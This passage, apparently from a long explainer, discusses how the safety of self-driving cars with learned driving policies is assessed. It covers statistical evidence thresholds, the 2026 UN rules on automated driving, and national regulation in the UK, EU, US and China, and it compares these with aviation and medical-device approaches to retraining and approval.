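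Simulation might shorten the wait, but only if the assessor has good reason to trust it in the rain. Suppose that, before any road driving, stress tests make the assessor 90% confident that the failure rate is no higher than 0.1 per million km. Under the conservative Bayesian method, the car then needs about 830,000 failure-free km to give 95% confidence that it is within the limit. It has already driven a million, so the verdict would change to permitted. If the initial confidence is 80%, the car needs about 1.7 million km, and the verdict stays unproven. The decision depends on whether the assessor can justify 90% instead of 80%, so the assessor should look for defeaters of that judgment first. A single track test in which the real car fails to see a pedestrian whom the simulated car detected might undermine the 90% figure.

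A competence profile can help the operator decide which routes to test first, but it can't prove that the car is safe in night rain. If the car's forecasts of its own performance turn out to be accurate in these conditions, self-assessment could help more directly by letting the operator cancel trips with poor forecasts. The operator would then need to collect its evidence while cancelling those trips, because the failure rate on the remaining trips would differ from the rate on all trips.

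#### Tunnels

The agent's high confidence can't outweigh 12 failures in tunnels. If the car predicted success on those trips, its predictions are unreliable in tunnels, and the operator has reason to check them elsewhere too.

The profile and the stress tests help engineers find the cause. If the agent's predicted return falls sharply just after the car enters a tunnel, engineers can recreate that moment in simulation and vary the lighting, the speed and the traffic. They also need to check which component failed, because further reinforcement learning might not help if the cameras adjusted too slowly to the dark.

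A repair alone doesn't reverse the verdict, because the repaired version needs its own evidence that it is safe in tunnels, such as 3 million km without a failure. The operator also has to check that the repair hasn't made the car worse in daylight.

The verdict could also change if the failures were not independent. If all 12 happened on one night when the lights failed in a single tunnel, they would be closer to one event than to twelve. With one event in 4 million km, the lower bound falls to about 0.01 per million km and the upper bound is about 1.2. The verdict would be "unproven" instead of "unfit", and the operator would still have to keep the car out of tunnels.

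## What evidence do regulators require?

In the worked example, the operator and the assessor agreed on a limit of one serious failure per million kilometres before seeing any results. Regulators rarely set a number like that. They usually require a company to explain why its car is safe enough, and they differ over who checks the explanation and when. Their road rules apply to the whole driving system, so a policy trained by reinforcement learning needs no separate approval.

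### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body where governments agree on technical rules for vehicles, adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. The rules come in two texts because they fall under two treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement, in which one country's authority approves a type of vehicle before sale and other countries that apply the regulation accept the approval. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that also suits countries that do not require approval before sale, such as the United States.

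Regulation 185 can take effect in late January 2027 at the earliest. The United Nations (2026) issued the formal notice on 30 July, and the regulation takes effect six months later unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object. The European Commission (2025) has explained that a six-month wait is normal for such regulations. Reports disagreed about when the rules would take effect. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave roughly one month, while CLEPA's *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), from the association of European parts suppliers, gave late 2026 or early 2027. The month given by UN News may have referred to the notice, which came five weeks after the vote.

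The Global Technical Regulation has no single starting date for companies. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), the vote establishes the regulation, and each member country then begins adopting some or all of it into national law. A country that finds it can't must explain why in writing.

Both texts require much the same evidence:

- an audited safety management system, meaning the company's procedures for finding and controlling risks throughout the life of the vehicles
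- a safety case for the driving system
- results from simulation, test tracks and real roads, with proof that the simulator is credible
- monitoring and reports once the vehicles are in service
- a device on board that records safety-relevant data

The draft that governments published for comment in January was very detailed in places. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and their suppliers in the United States, objected that the rules on simulators extended to the qualifications of individual employees. The draft also required an independent review of the safety case, but didn't specify whether the reviewer had to come from outside the company. Authorities could test the car themselves but didn't have to.

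At least one clause in the draft addresses a failure that has already happened. It required a car to stay where it is after a collision unless a police officer or similar official directs it to move. A Cruise taxi in San Francisco detected an impact and then pulled over with a pedestrian underneath, which the clause would have prohibited. The carmakers object that officials may take a long time to arrive in parts of the United States.

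### A competent and careful driver

The rules require an automated car to drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human driver, which is a higher standard than the average driver meets. Before the UK wrote its own law, its official law reform advisers, including the Scottish Law Commission, consulted on three possible standards: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer than the average driver. Some respondents thought all three were too low.

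Nobody can look up how often a competent and careful driver crashes, so a company has to construct the comparison. *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, from the vehicle regulation tracking website GlobalAutoRegs, summarises the guidance that officials agreed on in July. Manufacturers have to explain how they define a competent and careful driver and how they apply that definition, and they have to allow for national differences. They may compare the car with a reference driver, check for the behaviour expected of a careful driver, or combine approaches. The guidance does not rank any approach above the others. If manufacturers use data on real drivers, they have to select and interpret it appropriately.

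Before deployment, Waymo compared its cars with its own model of an attentive driver, and it has since compared their crash rates with those of local drivers. Evaluators might instead assess behaviour by listing what careful drivers do near a school, such as slowing down before any child appears, and checking that the car does the same.

The choice of reference driver can determine whether a crash counts against the automated car. Suppose a child runs out 25 metres ahead of a car that is travelling at 50 km/h and can brake at 7 metres per second squared. A driver who responds in 0.7 seconds needs about 23.5 metres and stops in time. A driver who responds in 1.2 seconds needs about 30 metres and hits the child at about 31 km/h. If the automated car hits the child at 20 km/h, it has done worse than the first driver and better than the second. A company could argue that either driver is competent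 and careful, so an authority needs to examine the response time assumed for the reference driver before the results.

The guidance is not final. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the World Forum was due to consider it in November 2026 and may adopt it in March 2027, about two months after Regulation 185 could take effect. The first applicants may have to choose their reference driver before the guidance is adopted.

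### Why there are few pass marks

An older UN rule, Regulation No. 157, sets a fixed pass mark for systems that keep a car in its lane. According to the text on Lexploria, it specifies the minimum gap to the vehicle in front at each speed. At 60 km/h (16.67 metres per second), the gap must be at least 1.6 seconds, or 26.7 metres. Different inspectors can measure this on a test track and should get the same answer. For conditions it doesn't specify, the rule also uses the standard of a competent and careful driver.

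Keeping a safe gap is one small part of driving. A car that drives itself in a city also has to deal with cyclists, roadworks, school buses and people directing traffic by hand, often several at once. Nobody has a complete list of such situations, and a separate numerical requirement for each would be out of date as soon as the streets changed. The Japanese official who co-chaired the drafting group said that the new rules therefore rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass or fail criteria, according to meeting notes reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

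The drawback is that different authorities can reach different verdicts on the same evidence. The carmakers point out that the draft required a company to deal with "reasonably foreseeable" situations but didn't say how many scenarios are enough. They raise the same objection to "behavioural competency", the draft's closest term to what researchers mean by competence, because the draft didn't specify how to assess it, what counts as a pass or who decides. In a paper from September, listed in GlobalAutoRegs (2026), British officials also point out that Regulation 185 contains some requirements with no instructions for assessing them, and some instructions with no matching requirement.

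### National rules

#### United Kingdom

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets up a national system for authorising self-driving cars. To be authorised, a car must be able to drive itself safely and legally, and a named company must be responsible for making sure it continues to do so. The company commits an offence if it gives the authorities false safety information or withholds information that matters to safety.

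UK ministers must issue a statement of safety principles that aims for self-driving cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for safer roads overall. The government's *Automated vehicles statement of safety principles* (June 2026) sets out draft principles and discusses both how careful drivers behave and safety outcomes. In 2025 the government said it planned to have the full system working in the second half of 2027, so no company has yet had to meet the final version.

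Automated taxis could meet the Act's first aim but not its second. If they drove more safely than careful humans but mostly replaced train journeys, they would still add crashes to the roads.

#### European Union

Regulation 2022/1426 has applied to fully automated vehicles since 2022, and the current version dates from March 2026. According to the text on EUR-Lex, driving systems are too complex for tests alone, so manufacturers must also document that the system is free of unreasonable risks in the relevant scenarios throughout its life. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out how to derive those scenarios: manufacturers start from the operational design domain, work out which behaviours the car needs there, and add critical situations and technical failures. Of the road rules compared here, this comes closest to a method for breaking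 competence down by operating condition.

The 2022 text also suggests a figure of one death per 10 million hours of operation, though only as an example. At an average of 40 km/h, that is one death per 400 million km. By the 3/*n* rule, a company would need 30 million hours without a death to show this with 95% confidence, which would take 1,000 vehicles nearly seven years at 12 hours a day. A company can use the figure to guide its risk calculations, but could not confirm it by driving before approval.

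#### United States

Under federal law, NHTSA regulates vehicle design and performance, while the states regulate drivers and vehicle operation. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal standards, but no federal standard yet tests how well an automated system drives. Once vehicles are on the road, NHTSA can investigate defects and order recalls.

The agency is revising its voluntary guidance and opened a year-long consultation on 31 July 2026. Possible chapters include safety cases, behavioural competencies and validation methods, though companies would not have to follow them. The agency has also been looking for rules to remove. In January it asked for comments on standards that may no longer serve a safety purpose, according to Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026).

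California has stricter rules than the federal government. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. Each company must state the domain in which its cars will operate. The department can suspend a permit, as it did with Cruise. Since July 2026, police have been able to issue a company a notice of noncompliance when its driverless car breaks a traffic law.

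#### China

China is preparing a mandatory national standard for complete automated driving systems but has none in force. Its representative told the UN working party in January that the national rules follow the draft global regulation and add more detailed provisions, according to the notes in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). If those provisions include fixed tests, China will be a useful comparison with countries that rely mainly on safety cases.

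### Operating conditions, learned policies and retraining

An assessor of a learned policy would want results for each operating condition, evidence about the policy itself, and new evidence whenever the developer retrains the policy. The table shows to what extent each set of rules requires each of these.

| Rules | Results by operating condition | Evidence about the learned policy | New evidence after retraining |
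|---|---|---|---|
| UN | The safety case covers the stated domain, with no set failure rate for each condition | Only as part of the system | Thresholds for updates still under discussion |
| UK | Authorisation is for stated places and circumstances | Only as part of the system | The company must keep the car up to the standard |
| EU | Scenarios must come from the domain | Only as part of the system | Needed if the change affects the approval |
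| US federal | None before deployment | None | None before release |
| California | The company states its conditions | Only as part of the system | Needed for a wider domain, but not for every update |
| China | Awaiting the final standard | Awaiting the final standard | The industry ministry approves updates to systems that drive themselves |

Regulators have good reason to assess the whole car, since that is what the public encounters on the road. But if the evidence covers only the whole car, nobody outside the company knows how much its safety depends on the safety layer. And when the policy is retrained, an assessor would have no earlier results for the policy itself to compare with the new ones.

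The problem is harder with end-to-end systems. In October, Japan raised this with the UN drafting group in a paper which says it is hard to see how such a system makes decisions, to reproduce its behaviour and to find the cause of an accident. Japan proposes that the group identify the issues, discuss whether these systems need their own requirements, and only then amend the rules. The group has until January 2029 to deliver its proposals, so specific requirements are probably years away.

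The same list of work includes software updates. A separate UN regulation already requires manufacturers to manage these updates and check whether each one affects an approved system. That check is difficult to apply to a retrained network, because a small change in training can alter behaviour in a situation nobody tested. The Netherlands has proposed an "AI management system", under which audits of the company would cover training data, testing, model changes and monitoring. One stated advantage is that authorities would not have to re-approve model updates.

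Auditing a company's procedure for testing new policies would be practical for companies that release software every few weeks. The audit would show that the procedure is sound, but a bad policy can still pass a sound procedure. For example, the Waymo software that drove past stopped school buses had passed the company's release process.

### Aviation and medical devices

Aviation authorities address the learned component itself in more detail. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its second set of guidance on machine learning in March 2024. Under this guidance, an applicant has to define the operating domains of both the aircraft and the learned model, show that the data cover the model's domain, and test the model on data not used to train it. EASA also assumes that the developer freezes the model before approval.

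It covers supervised and unsupervised learning, in which a network learns from an existing data set, and leaves reinforcement learning to a later edition. A likely reason is that a reinforcement learning agent creates its own data, so an inspector has no fixed set to examine for gaps. The York researchers used written plans instead of a data set in AMLAS-RL for the same reason.

Medical regulators have concentrated on retraining. In guidance completed in December 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the maker of a device that uses AI submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its application. The plan describes the changes the maker expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and the risks they bring. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application, but changes outside the plan may need one. The guidance has no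 separate route for reinforcement learning.

A similar plan could work for cars. A developer might get permission in advance to retrain its policy on new recordings from streets where it already operates, as long as the new version passes agreed tests in every listed condition. The developer would have to apply again to change the reward function or operate in a new city. Unlike the Dutch proposal, this plan would require each update to pass product tests that an authority had seen beforehand. It would still miss weaknesses too rare for those tests to find.

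### Prescribed tests or the company's own case

Consumer groups and carmakers both think the idea of a "competent and careful driver" is too vague. Consumer Reports (2026), an American non-profit that tests products, told NHTSA that the idea is sound but insufficient without objective criteria. In their comments, the carmakers asked for measurable, scenario-based criteria and noted that NHTSA itself has said the data and methods for such standards don't exist yet.

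Prescribed tests have public support. In a December 2024 Consumer Reports survey of 2,130 American adults, 59% strongly supported a "vision test" to check that automated cars detect and respond to people, vehicles and objects as well as a human would, and another 20% somewhat supported it. Respondents were judging the idea rather than a detailed test. Simple tests would still be worthwhile because some failures have been simple. Avride's cars, for example, changed lanes into other vehicles and hit stationary objects, and an inspector could check for both problems in an afternoon.

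Tests can also expose what documents leave out. In comments on draft EU rules for cars that cross borders, the European Transport Safety Council, a road safety campaign group, argued that an audit is not enough to show that a car follows another country's traffic rules, and that someone should check it on that country's roads. It also complained that the draft required cars to anticipate danger but included no explicit assessment of whether they do. NHTSA is examining the same question after a Waymo hit a child outside a school in Santa Monica.

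Relying on such tests is particularly hard to justify for learned policies, because a developer that knows the test can train on it millions of times in a simulator. The policy may then pass and still fail in variants, as the repaired Go programs did. The tests can expose a bad driver, but by the 3/*n* rule, even a perfect result in 100 independent trials shows only that the car fails in less than about 3% of such situations, which is far too weak to establish safety.

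Rules that prescribe only the outcome also cause problems. One clause in the draft said that the car's driving "shall not cause collisions". The carmakers answered that no driving system can meet an absolute ban, because sensors get blocked, other people make mistakes and cars need time to stop. They would prefer a requirement that the car be free of unreasonable risk, which is achievable but leaves open what counts as reasonable.

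The two approaches work better together. An authority could publish the kinds of situation it will test and the standard for passing, keep the exact scenarios secret, and change them for each application. A company would have to pass these tests before the authority considered its safety case, which would still be needed to cover rare events because an authority can run far too few trials to assess them. Regulation 185 allows this, since authorities may run their own tests, but an authority that never does so will depend on the company's results.

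### Self-certification or approval

The sharper dispute is over who decides whether the evidence is good enough. Under approval, an authority examines the evidence before the car goes on sale, whereas under self-certification the manufacturer judges it and the authority steps in if something goes wrong.

The carmakers defend self-certification by arguing that NHTSA lacks the legal power and staff to approve safety cases in advance, and that no country has the expertise to assess one in the depth the draft required. They also object that the draft set no time limit for a decision and no way to appeal, so a slow review could delay cars that would save lives. They accept that safety cases are useful, but want NHTSA to audit the documents and concentrate on problems that appear after deployment.

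Consumer Reports replies that a safety case nobody outside the company has checked is only the company's statement about itself. It doesn't insist on government approval. NHTSA could evaluate the case itself or require an independent expert to do so. Using independent experts would partly address the shortage of expertise, but they would need access to the company's simulator and logs, and the company would probably be paying them. The carmakers want to allow reviewers from a separate part of the same company, which is how Waymo arranges its reviews now.

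In American lawsuits, lawyers for an injured person can demand a company's internal documents, and carmakers want protection against having their safety analyses used as admissions of fault. Without that protection, engineers may hesitate to record doubts that an honest safety case should include. But it could also deprive people injured by a known weakness of their best evidence that the company knew about it.

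Neither self-certification nor approval before sale deals well with a fleet whose software changes every few weeks. Waymo's faulty release reached the road under self-certification. Approval before sale would have stopped it only if the update had triggered a new review and that review had included a bus that kept its stop arm out long enough to expose the fault. For a learned policy, the rule on updates may therefore matter more than the choice between approval and self-certification.

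#### Reports after deployment

The US and UN systems both depend on regulators learning about failures quickly. In the United States, companies must report certain crashes that involve automated driving. In 2026, NHTSA applied to continue this requirement for three years, with changes that reduce the burden on companies and focus on critical safety information. The UN rules go further by requiring prompt notice of critical events and regular reports on trends.

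Consumer Reports wants the American reports to include the miles driven, because a count of crashes means little without them. It also wants them to include whether the car was outside its operational design domain, whether a system failed and whether a remote assistant was involved. In its January 2026 survey, 89% of respondents thought companies should have to report collisions and other dangerous incidents. If the reports also broke down the miles by operating condition, outsiders could calculate a bound on the failure rate in rain or darkness, which they can't do now.

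The carmakers warn that broad definitions would fill the reports with trivial incidents. Under the draft UN rules, an injury could count if someone sought medical attention, which the carmakers think might include buying a bandage at a pharmacy. An incident might also count because a car was towed for minor damage to a sensor. These objections to the thresholds are reasonable, but serious events alone are too rare to give an early warning.

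The European Commission has looked for signals that come before a crash, using a data set with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Given a random crash and a random stretch of normal driving, the distance to the vehicle ahead would rank the crash as riskier about 88% of the time, and the time left before a collision at current speeds would do so about 83% of the time. But the data came from human drivers, and a learned policy may fail in ways these measures miss. For example, the Waymos that passed school buses would have had a clear road ahead, so neither measure would probably have signaled a risk.
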